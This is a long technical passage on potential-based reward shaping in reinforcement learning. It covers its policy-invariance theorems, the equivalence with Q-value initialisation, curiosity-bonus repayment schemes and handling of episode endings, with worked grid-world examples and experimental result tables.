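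Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same ideal in terms of delay. Laud's "reward horizon" is the time between taking an action and being able to tell its worth. This can be very long when the only reward comes at the goal. Rewarding the agent for the value it gains by moving from one state to the next reduces the horizon to a single step.

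A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, so the practical advice is to approximate it, and the approximation can be crude. Ng, Harada and Russell tried two kinds of approximation in their experiments, one based on distance and the other on subgoals.

For distance, they used the grid with unreliable moves mentioned earlier, where an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. The start and the goal were in opposite corners, each step had a reward of −1, and there was no discounting. The randomness also satisfies the theorem's condition for γ = 1, because it eventually carries any policy to the goal. From most squares, an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, since the random moves roughly cancel out. A square that is d moves from the goal, counting rows plus columns (the *Manhattan distance*), should therefore take about d/0.8 steps. As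 each step costs 1, this suggests the potential

Φ₀(s) = −d/0.8

On a 10 × 10 grid, for example, the start is 18 moves away and would have a potential of −22.5.

The potential immediately separates good attempts from bad ones. Away from the walls, an attempt to move closer has an average shaped reward of −1 + 1 = 0, and an attempt to move further away has −1 − 1 = −2. Without shaping, both have −1. The experiments also used 0.5Φ₀, which underestimates the journey time by half. The averages are then −0.5 and −1.5, so attempts to move closer still earn more, but by a smaller margin.

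In the second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Its position alone no longer says how much of the task is left, so the state also has to record which flags it has. The potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − k − 0.5)/5

where k is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The formula treats the four flags and the goal as five equal stages, and the 0.5 places the agent halfway through its current one. If t is 50, the potential is −45 at the start, −35 after the first flag and −5 after the fourth. Each flag is worth a bonus of 10, but between flags the potential is flat and gives no hint about where the next one is. A second potential, Φ₁, used a finer estimate.

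Klassen reproduces learning curves that compare shaped with unshaped agents on both tasks. Ng, Harada and Russell concluded that potentials of these kinds can cut learning time substantially. Both tasks were small, though, and the researchers had a good idea of what V* looked like in each. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a sensible estimate of V* helps than that designers will usually have one.

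### Shaping as a first guess

A designer can also use an estimate of V* to set the agent's initial Q-values, leaving the reward unchanged. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for tabular Q-learning this is equivalent to using the estimate as the shaping potential.

The proof compares two learners. One has a table of initial values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping term. The other receives no shaping, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Both go through the same sequence of moves. After each move, Q-learning changes one entry by the learning rate α times an error, which for the shaped learner is

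r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

As long as the second learner's entries are still higher by exactly Φ, its error is

r + γ max (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

The first learner receives the potentials through its reward and the second through its initial table values, but both make the same update at each step. Since their tables differ by Φ at the start, they differ by Φ throughout.

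Two moves on the chain show the mechanism at work, with a learning rate of 0.5, no discounting and Q₀ = 0:

| Move | Entry in the shaped learner's table | Entry in the unshaped learner's table |
|---|---|---|
| Forward from s₁ to s₂ | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Back from s₂ to s₁ | 0 → −1.5 | 3 → 1.5 |

On the second move, the shaped learner receives −4 and adds its current estimate of 1 for s₁, so its error is −3. The unshaped learner receives −1, also adds an estimate of 1 for s₁, and subtracts its earlier prediction of 3, so its error is also −3.

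For the two learners to behave alike, they must also choose actions alike. Wiewiora shows that they do if the rule for choosing depends only on the differences between the action values in a state. Three such rules are always taking the best action, ε-greedy exploration, which usually takes the best action and otherwise a random one, and softmax, which gives better actions higher probabilities. Choosing actions in proportion to their values would not qualify. Two actions worth 1 and 2 would have probabilities of 33% and 67%, but if Φ added 10 to both values, the probabilities would be 48% and 52%.

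Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other methods that, like Q-learning, update each estimate from the next one. The result does not automatically carry over to neural networks, as Bahrpeyma cautions, because an update for one state also changes the network's estimates for others. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the result fails if the potential changes during training. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions "unrealistically strict". That seems fair for large problems, where there may be no table of estimates to fill in and a shaping term is then often the easier way to supply the same knowledge.

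Where the equivalence holds, it explains why learning can be slow even with a good potential. The agent's starting estimates are effectively the potential plus the initial values in its table. Müller and Kudenko used the ideal potential, Φ = V*, on a 25 × 25 grid. The agent learned quickly when the table started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when it started at −1 or 1. When the table starts at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to keep trying all of them. When it starts at −1, a wrong move that earns slightly less than 0 looks better than a right move the agent hasn't tried, so the agent may keep repeating the wrong one.

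The equivalence also means that potential-based shaping follows Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about how to act into the initial value estimates, even though the potential is supplied through the reward. The potential sets the agent's initial expectations, which experience then corrects. If someone moves the goal square and the designer forgets to update the potential, the agent will set off in the wrong direction and waste time, but the best policy under its shaped reward is still to go to the new goal.

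### An invariant mistake

The proof guarantees that the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the task reward R, not that R expresses what the designer wants. Bahrpeyma observes that the available reward is often only an imperfect proxy for the intended objective, and potential-based shaping preserves its imperfections.

Potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies exactly. Suppose the walking robot's penalty of −1 per step is part of its task reward, so that falling over at once has a return of −1 and walking to the door has a return of −10. The designer now adds a potential equal to minus the number of steps to the door, and 0 once a run has ended. The starting potential is −30, so shaping adds 30 to both undiscounted returns, making them 29 for falling and 20 for walking. Falling still returns 9 more than walking, as it would under any other potential. Müller and Kudenko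 likewise conclude that in tasks with a goal state, the incentive to finish there must come from the original reward, because shaping of this kind cannot create it.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't correct a badly chosen discount factor, since the theorem compares two processes with the same γ. A potential might help the agent that preferred the slippery route at γ = 0.9 find that route sooner, but a designer who wants the lowest average number of moves still has to change R or γ.

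## Whether any other form of shaping is safe

According to the converse of Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, no other form of bonus can have the same guarantee as potential-based shaping: for any F that is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R. Potential-based shaping requires a number for every state, but some advice does not come in that form. The earlier bonus for pushing a cart the way its pole leans is advice about an action. Adding it directly to the reward is simpler than inventing a potential with the same effect, but it lacks the guarantee.

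Once the designer has fixed F, the theorem guarantees that there is some environment and task that F spoils, but not that F will do any harm in the environment the designer has in mind.

### A counterexample with two routes

Suppose a robot can get from square A to square D in two moves, either through B or through C. The designer pays it 1 for entering B and nothing for any other move. No potential can produce this bonus, because potential-based shaping adds γ²Φ(D) − Φ(A) on both routes. Now let the task reward be 0.5 for the move from C to D and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, the returns are:

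| Route | Task reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Route C has the higher task return, but B has the higher shaped return. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 would not make it safe in general, because a task reward of 0.005 would then lead to the same wrong choice. Whenever a bonus adds δ more to the return on one route than on another of the same length, it will make the agent choose the wrong route if the task return is δ/2 higher on the other.

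Jenner and colleagues turn this comparison into a test. They call two such routes a *diamond*, and the difference between their discounted bonuses the *curl*, by analogy with vector calculus. Potential-based shaping has zero curl on every diamond. For γ below 1, shaping with zero curl on every diamond is also potential-based if any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that meet in a common state. A grid without a final square meets this condition when the agent can undo every move, because it can return to the starting state after either one.

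A designer can therefore test a bonus without guessing at a potential. For example, suppose a bonus pays 1 for each move to the right, with γ = 0.99. Going right and then left earns 1, while going left and then right earns 0.99. These totals differ, so no potential produces this bonus. Parr gives a simpler requirement for the case without discounting, which is that the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero.

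Some bonuses are potential-based without looking like it. If runs never end and γ is below 1, a constant bonus of c on every step is the shaping term for a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. This bonus stops being safe when the agent can end the run early, as the walking robot did by falling over.

### Harmless in one environment

A bonus that is not potential-based can still leave the optimal policy unchanged, although it is easy to misread the theorem as ruling this out. Harutyunyan and colleagues, for instance, write in their main text that the potential-based form is necessary for leaving the task unchanged, and add in a footnote that this assumes no knowledge of the environment's dynamics. The assumption matters because another bonus can be safe in a particular environment. On the four-state chain, the simple bonus of 3 for forward steps is not potential-based, yet at γ = 0.99 the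 agent still does best by going straight to the goal.

Doubling every reward is another example. It amounts to setting F = R, which never changes the optimal policy even though it is seldom potential-based. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* list such scaling as a special case of the theorem, but that seems to be a mistake. The theorem is about bonuses that must be safe for every task reward, whereas R is safe for its own task but could change the optimal policy of another.

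The 1999 proof assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other, so a robot might cross the whole warehouse in one move. Most designers can rule out such jumps, but Jenner and colleagues show that this does little to make other bonuses safe. They consider a designer who knows that certain transitions are impossible but not which of the remaining ones occur, or how often. Potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. This applies to a designer who knows that the floor is a grid but not where the walls are.

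The result also requires the bonus to be safe for every task reward. To use any other form of shaping safely, the designer needs specific knowledge of the task, such as its transition probabilities or its reward.

### The full set of safe changes

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what becomes possible when the designer knows everything: the transitions, the discount factor and the task reward. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as R if, and only if, there is some function Ψ that assigns a number to each state so that

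E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R and for no others. Ψ turns out to be the optimal value function of the new reward. The optimal actions must reach that value exactly, and the others may fall short of it by any amount at all.

In the chain, stepping forward is always the optimal action under the task reward, so the test requires equality for forward steps. With Ψ set to 0 at the goal, this fixes Ψ in every other state, and we only need to check that a step back is worth less.

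| State | Forward, γ = 0.99 | Back, γ = 0.99 | Forward, γ = 0.999 | Back, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₂ | 101.99 | 100.94 | 103.80 | 104.59 |
| s₃ | 101.00 | 99.97 | 101.90 | 102.69 |
| s₄ | 100.00 | 98.99 | 100.00 | 100.80 |

At γ = 0.99 the bonus passes the test in every state, but at 0.999 it fails in every state where the agent can step back. The test uses the optimal actions under R, which the designer hoped the agent would find, so it is more useful for understanding why a bonus worked than for choosing one.

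Passing the test also protects less than potential-based shaping does, since the chain's bonus passes at γ = 0.99 but still ranks some inferior policies wrongly. Skalse and colleagues remark that since practical algorithms may not find the best policy, it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies. Their paper also identifies the changes that preserve two other things a designer might care about:

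| What stays the same | Changes of reward that preserve it in a known environment |
|---|---|
| Optimal action values, Q* | Redistribution among next states |
| The softmax policy computed from those values | Redistribution and potential-based shaping, alone or together |
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that meets the condition on Ψ |

*Redistribution* means changing the rewards for the different outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. Suppose the robot's attempt to move forward succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a slip. Adding a bonus of 20 for success and a penalty of 80 for a slip changes the average reward by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0, so every action keeps the same value, whatever the task.

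But suppose the real floor is a little drier than the simulated one, so attempts succeed with probability 0.9. The same numbers now average 18 − 8 = 10 per attempt, which rewards the robot for moving forward even when this doesn't help it reach the goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between two environments, a redistribution that is harmless in the first can produce any average reward in the second. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its terms cancel along every run, regardless of the run's probability.

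### Advice about actions

The alternative to giving up the potential-based form is to let the potential depend on more than the state. Forbes and colleagues give a general condition for when this is safe. If a run ends at step N, the shaping rewards from step t onwards add

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

to the return, where Φ_t is the potential at step t. The optimal policies stay the same if the average of this quantity does not depend on the action the agent takes at step t. (The potential at the end of the run, Φ_N, needs care of its own, which the next section describes.) An ordinary potential passes because Φ_t depends only on the state, and the agent is already in that state when it acts.

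Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) attached potentials to actions as well, in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their shaping term is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum along a run cancels as before, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which does depend on the action. The shaped value of each action is lower than its task value by that action's potential. To get the original optimal policy back, the agent has to add the potential again when it chooses, taking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

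An agent that doesn't add the potentials back before choosing an action can do the opposite of what the designer advised. Suppose going left is worth 10 on the task and going right is worth 9. The designer correctly recommends left by giving it a potential of 3 and right a potential of 0. Shaping subtracts these potentials, leaving 7 for left and 9 for right, so an agent that takes the higher value goes right. Adding the potentials back restores the values to 10 and 9.

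Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a designer who wants to encourage one action in one state. The designer might give that action a potential of 1 and leave all others at 0. Without discounting, the agent then receives 0 − 1 = −1 for following the advice, unless its next state and action also have a high potential. The designer could fix this by setting potentials for whatever comes next, but that requires knowing where the action leads.

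The formula also includes the next action, which an ordinary reward function does not. Forbes and colleagues report that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan offered a second version that uses the previous action instead, but this version also takes two actions, while the standard reward takes one.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by replacing a rough estimate of the distance to the goal with a better one. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that this is safe if the shaping term is

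F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. They proved the same for several agents learning together. There the shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, that is, the combinations of policies from which no agent can gain by departing alone.

The two times are essential. Suppose the potential of square B is 5 when the robot arrives, and an update lowers it to 2 before the robot leaves. Ignoring the discount, the robot gains 5 on arrival, and under the formula it loses 5 on leaving. If a programmer computes both potentials from the latest version, the robot loses only 2 and keeps a net gain of 3. An occasional gain like this might not matter much, but if the potential falls because the robot visited B, as it would with a potential based on novelty, the robot has some control over these gains and can learn to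 seek them.

Stored experience can cause a similar error even when the programmer has paired the potentials correctly. Many algorithms store past transitions in a *replay buffer* and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma lists replay buffers among the features of modern systems that affect whether the guarantees hold.

To see how they could break one, suppose A and the goal both have a potential of 0 throughout, and B's potential falls from 5 to 2 between two runs. Each run goes from A through B to the goal:

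| Run | Shaping from A to B | Shaping from B to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, with Φ(B) = 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Later, with Φ(B) = 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| First half of the earlier run joined to second half of the later one | 5 | −2 | 3 |

The shaping rewards cancel out in both real runs. But an algorithm such as Q-learning updates its estimates from single transitions, so it can combine the early record of reaching B with the late record of leaving it. The estimate then includes 3 points that the agent did not earn in any run. A route that is better by 1 point on the task would be estimated as 2 points worse than this one.

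Storing only the task reward and recomputing the shaping from the current potential avoids the mismatch, because every transition in an update then uses the same potential. But the agent's value estimates still contain the old potential. They have to shift in each state by the amount the potential changed there, and if the potential changes often, they may never catch up.

### Turning any bonus into a potential

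Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to spare designers the work of inventing potentials. In their method the designer writes any bonus, which they call R†, and the agent learns a potential that reproduces it. Alongside its ordinary action values, the agent keeps a second table Φ(s, a), which starts at zero and learns the value of receiving −R†. After each move it changes one entry by a learning rate β times

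−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Once the table has settled, this error is zero on average, so the shaping term for action-dependent advice, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals R†(s, a) on average. The agent therefore receives the designer's bonus, on average, in a potential-based form.

On the 20 × 20 grid where the plain bonus had failed, the new method sped up learning considerably. It also did best on the pole-balancing task, balancing the pole reliably after 30 episodes. Because the potential depends on actions, the agent should add it back when choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent needed to add back only the potential's initial values, which were zero, so it could skip this step.

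Behboudian and colleagues found that this last step was wrong. At time t, the shaped value of an action is lower than its task value by the current potential Φ_t(s, a), not the initial one. Starting the table at zero therefore corrects only the agent's first choice.

There is also reason to doubt that the method could work as intended. If the shaping term equals R† on average, an agent that follows any fixed policy long enough for the table's values to settle receives the same average reward as it would from the plain bonus. So if the plain bonus favours circling, the shaping term should too.

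The original experiments did not reveal the flaw because they used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested harmful advice on a 2 × 2 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ = 0.3, and an "expert" that gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent using the original method failed to settle on the best route, even with more exploration. When the agent added Φ_t to its values before choosing an action, it learned the best route.

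However, when the expert gave good advice by rewarding moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice makes the potential more and more negative as training proceeds. The correction uses the latest potential, while the rewards already in the agent's estimates came from earlier, less negative ones. The agent therefore subtracts more than it received, and the difference counts against the actions the expert recommended.

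### Fading the guidance out

A designer can also withdraw the guidance as learning proceeds, as Skinner's trainers did with the pigeon. Behboudian and colleagues propose a method of this kind, which they call *policy invariant explicit shaping*. The agent learns its action values Q from the task reward alone and keeps the table Φ separately. When it acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest

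Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since Φ holds the value of the negated advice, subtracting it favours what the expert recommends. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent acts on Q alone.

In their experiments, the agent found the best route on the 2 × 2 grid with the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on the 20 × 20 grid and on a pole-balancing task. But the researchers chose different fading rates to suit good and bad advice. On the small grid, bad advice lasted 5 episodes and good advice 50. A designer who can tell in advance that advice is bad could discard it, and the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when someone fades bad advice at the speed that suits good advice.

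More commonly, designers multiply a bonus in the reward by a weight that shrinks to zero. Either way, the guarantee applies after the guidance has gone, and it depends on the agent continuing to explore and learn. If the bicycle's designers had faded out the bonus after the agent had learned to circle, circling would no longer have earned a bonus. But the agent would have had no experience of the goal, and would have had to unlearn circling with only the original sparse reward. Forbes and colleagues raise the related objection that fading protects the optimal policy by leaving the agent without guidance for part of its training.

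### Curiosity bonuses

Curiosity bonuses do not fit the earlier formulas, because they depend on the agent's history. A square that is new on one visit is familiar on the next, so no fixed function of the state, the action and the next state can describe its novelty.

One way around this is to base the potential on what the agent knows. Forbes and colleagues credit Eck and colleagues (2016) with a version for agents that cannot fully observe their state. Such an agent keeps a belief b, a set of probabilities for the states it might be in, and the shaping term is γΦ(b′) − Φ(b). If Φ measures how certain the agent is of its position, the agent is rewarded once for finding a landmark. Getting lost again brings a penalty of about the same size, so the agent cannot gain reward by repeatedly losing and finding its way. But a designer still has to write the potential by hand, and most curiosity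 bonuses come from a count or a neural network rather than a potential.

Forbes and colleagues start from the bonus instead. In *potential-based intrinsic motivation*, the agent receives its curiosity bonus F_t as usual on every move but the last. On the last move it gives everything back:

F′ = −(γ⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾F₀ + γ⁻⁽ᴺ⁻²⁾F₁ + … + γ⁻¹F_{N−2})

If the bonuses were 1, 0.5 and 0.2 and there is no discounting, the agent loses 1.7 at the end. With γ = 0.99, it loses about 1.09 for a bonus of 1 received nine moves earlier, because later rewards have less weight. The curiosity bonuses and the final deduction have a discounted total of zero in every run, so they cannot make one run worth more than another.

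The guarantee must also hold partway through a run, when the agent has already collected some bonuses that will later be subtracted. The amount to be subtracted for those bonuses is the same whatever the agent does next, provided that each bonus depends only on what has happened up to the moment the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues call such a bonus *future-agnostic*. Most curiosity bonuses qualify, including those that reward prediction errors. The main exception is *empowerment*, which rewards an agent for being where its actions strongly influence what follows. The size of that bonus can depend on what the agent does later.

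If the bonuses are always positive, subtracting them all at the end of a run creates a large loss there, and the agent may at first learn to avoid the places where runs end, including the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried subtracting a running average of past bonuses from each new one, so that neither the adjusted bonuses nor the final subtraction would be large on average.

Their more general method, *generalized reward matching*, lets the designer decide when the agent repays. A function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t:

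F′_t = F_t − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ m(t, i) F_i

with the sum running over all steps i up to t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no repayment may come before its bonus. Immediate repayment cancels the bonus entirely. Repayment on the last move gives the first method. Between these extremes the agent can repay each bonus a fixed number of moves later, or at the end of the run if that comes sooner. Forbes and colleagues prove that every scheme of this kind is equivalent to some optimality-preserving potential, in their broad sense of a potential that may depend on the agent's history, and that every such potential is equivalent to some repayment scheme.

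### Curiosity with a key and a door

Forbes and colleagues tested these schemes in a small simulated room where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The task's only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The agent sees only part of the room and has at most 640 moves per episode. The curiosity bonus was α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited its current square in that episode, counted separately for when it is carrying the key. The table gives results after 10 million training steps for the strongest bonus they tried, α = 0.025, with γ = 0.995.

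| Reward | Training steps before convergence | Average moves per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 moves | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 1 move | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 move, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

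Without a bonus, the agent almost never found the goal. With the plain bonus, it reached the goal but took about 25 more moves than the best agents. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to procrastination, and a rough calculation supports them. Near the goal, waiting for one move reduces the value of the final reward by about 1 − γ = 0.005. Waiting on a square that the agent has just entered for the first time earns a bonus of 0.025/2 = 0.0125. A second wait earns 0.0083 and a third 0.00625, so each of the first three waits adds more reward than it loses.

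By the same arithmetic, the plain bonus should be harmless when α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, because a wait then loses the agent about 0.01 and gains it at most 0.0025. When the researchers tested this setting, the agent with the plain bonus needed 37.3 moves, against 35.9 for the agent with no bonus, but it converged in 1.46 million steps instead of 2.95 million. The agent that gave back its bonuses at the end, with the average subtracted, took slightly longer to converge, at 1.67 million steps. The plain bonus has no general guarantee, so it was a reasonable choice in that environment only for someone who had done the calculation or run the experiment.

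The speeds are somewhat uncertain, since each figure seems to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the room. The gap between 51.2 and 37.6 moves in the table is harder to dismiss. All the repayment schemes have the same optimal policies as the task, yet the agent that repaid at the end was still wandering after 10 million steps. Forbes and colleagues suggest that when repayment comes so late, the agent struggles to learn that the bonuses are worth nothing overall, so it keeps collecting them.

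## Why the same optimal policy does not mean the same learning

In potential-based shaping, the potentials along a run cancel except at the first and last states. The agent cannot choose where it starts, but it can often influence where it finishes. The last state adds γᴺΦ(s_N) to the return of an N-step run, so an agent can gain by finishing in a state with a high potential instead of the intended one.

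In an example by Grześ, an agent chooses between two moves, both of which end the run. One earns no task reward and leads to a state with potential 1,000. The other earns 100 and leads to a state with potential 10. The agent starts in a state with potential 0. The table shows what the agent receives for each move when γ = 0.9.

| Final state | Task reward | Shaped reward, potentials unchanged | Shaped reward, final potentials set to 0 |
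|---|---|---|---|
| Potential of 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Potential of 10 | 100 | 109 | 100 |

The agent prefers the worthless ending for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends restores the right choice. The last move then carries a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which cancels the potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the last move, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the agent can also choose which state to finish from.

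Without discounting, any final potential works as long as all the final states share it, which is why the four-state chain worked with a potential of 9 at the goal. With discounting, a shared potential other than zero gives the agent an incentive to shorten or lengthen its runs. At γ = 0.9, a final potential of 10 adds 9 to the return of a run that ends after one move, but only about 3.5 to one that ends after ten.

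Wrong final potentials can also mislead agents that learn together. Grześ describes a game in which two players each move twice and finish with 10, −10 or 9 points. The −10 outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because one player could secure 9 by changing its first move. A large enough potential on that outcome makes it an equilibrium.

### When time runs out

Most experimenters also stop a run after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that this final state depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return no longer means maximising the task return. The size of the error depends on the limit. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 50 steps leaves about 60% of the final state's potential in the return, and a limit of 324 leaves about 4%.

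Grześ would treat the cut-off like any other ending and set the potential there to zero. A square then has its usual potential in runs that pass through it and a potential of zero in runs that stop on it. This restores the guarantee, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if only the goal carries a task reward, every run that misses the goal has the same return, whether the robot ran out of time one square short or never moved. The paper therefore keeps the final potentials in its own shaping term, which loses the guarantee.

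How much this side effect matters depends on the learning algorithm. Algorithms that credit each action with all the reward that followed it can't learn anything from the shaping in a failed run, because the shaping rewards after any state s add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent did next. Q-learning updates its estimates one move at a time, so it can still use a failed run to learn which moves led to higher potentials.

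Another remedy applies when the time limit is only a convenience of training and not part of the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends that the learner act as if the run had continued, by adding its estimate of the last state's value to the rewards it has collected. The designer can then leave the potential unchanged at the cut-off. The shaped value of a state is its task value minus its potential, so an accurate estimate removes exactly the potential left at the cut-off. The two remedies should not be combined, because setting the potential to zero at the cut-off already removes it, and adding the estimated value would subtract it again.

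### The per-step term

Even when episode endings are handled correctly, the theorem only concerns which policies are best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) says that it guarantees the fixed point of learning but not the rate of convergence, and warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by drawing exploration away from useful states. Bahrpeyma observes that theory has good answers about whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original one, but far fewer about whether the shaped problem is easier to solve.

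Some of the trouble comes from the discount factor in the shaping term. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the term in two:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The bracket measures progress. The rest, which they call the per-step term, depends only on where the agent is after its move. It is a small bonus if the potential there is negative and a small charge if it is positive. Suppose a robot is 150 squares from its goal and γ = 0.99. The designer could use minus the distance as the potential, or add 300 to keep the numbers positive:

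| Move | Shaping reward, Φ = −distance | Shaping reward, Φ = 300 − distance |
|---|---|---|
| One square closer | 2.49 | −0.51 |
| Stay put | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| One square further away | 0.51 | −2.49 |

The moves rank in the same order under both potentials, with the same gaps between them, but a learner whose estimates all start at zero will behave very differently under each. Negative potentials have the same effect as setting the initial estimates too low, so the agent tends to repeat wrong steps, while positive potentials have the effect of setting them too high, so it keeps abandoning right steps to try the others.

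Müller and Kudenko work out when a potential gives the right first impression. If every entry in a Q-learning table starts at Q₀, the first update raises an entry when the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it when the shaped reward is below. Moves to a higher potential should therefore earn more than this threshold, and all other moves less. To arrange this, they add a constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state, which changes the reward for every move between such states by b. They choose

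b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the task reward for an ordinary move. With −1 per move, γ = 0.95 and a table of zeros, b is 1, and the designer has to subtract 20 from every potential.

No constant can put the threshold in the right place at every distance from the goal, because the per-step term varies with the potential. Müller and Kudenko therefore also replace Φ, scaled between 0 and 1, with 32^Φ. A step towards the goal then multiplies the potential by a fixed factor, so it earns a positive shaping reward at any distance if that factor is greater than 1/γ.

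Müller and Kudenko tested the constants on a grid, with tables whose values started at −1, 0 or 1. When the only task reward was 1 at the goal, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps if the constant matched the table, and otherwise failed. When each move had a reward of −1, the matching constant again did best, but some of the five runs converged very quickly and others not at all. This happened because final states must keep a potential of zero, so subtracting 20 from the potential everywhere else adds a bonus of 20 for ending an episode. Müller and Kudenko also treated the state at the 250-step cut-off as final, so some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out.

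The constant b also affected learning in agents that used neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and the reward is −1 per step, agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and did best with b = 1, as the formula suggests. In Cart Pole, where each step of balancing earns a reward of 1, agents with b at or below zero learned faster than unshaped ones, while those with b above zero barely learned.

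### Two mazes and 160 runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such effects with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. A PPO agent has one neural network that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates values. PPO shifts the policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate.

Their two tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, the agent has to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the single opening in a barrier, and the layout changes with every run. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into it ends the run with no reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and a run lasts at most 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of its surroundings.

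The experimenters compared several kinds of guidance, with ten runs of 3 million steps for each. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path around the barrier. They scaled both to −1 at the start. They also tried a one-sided bonus, which rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalise it for increasing that distance. They registered the main comparisons and statistical tests before starting.

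| Task and view | Guidance | Average success rate over training | Success rate at the end | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | None | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 of 10 |
| | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 of 10 |
| | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 |
| | One-sided bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | None | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2 of 10 |
| | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 of 10 |
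| | Shortest-path potential | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 of 10 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | None | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 10 |
| | Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0 of 10 |
| | Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0 of 10 |
| | One-sided bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | None | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0 of 10 |
| | Straight-line potential | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 |
| | Shortest-path potential | 0.65 | 0.68 | 3 of 10 |

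On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one with both views (p = 0.014 and 0.010 after correction for multiple comparisons). It also beat no guidance, though only just with the larger view (p = 0.0499, against 0.007 with the smaller). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference on the lava task, but it slowed learning on the wall task with the smaller view (p = 0.002).

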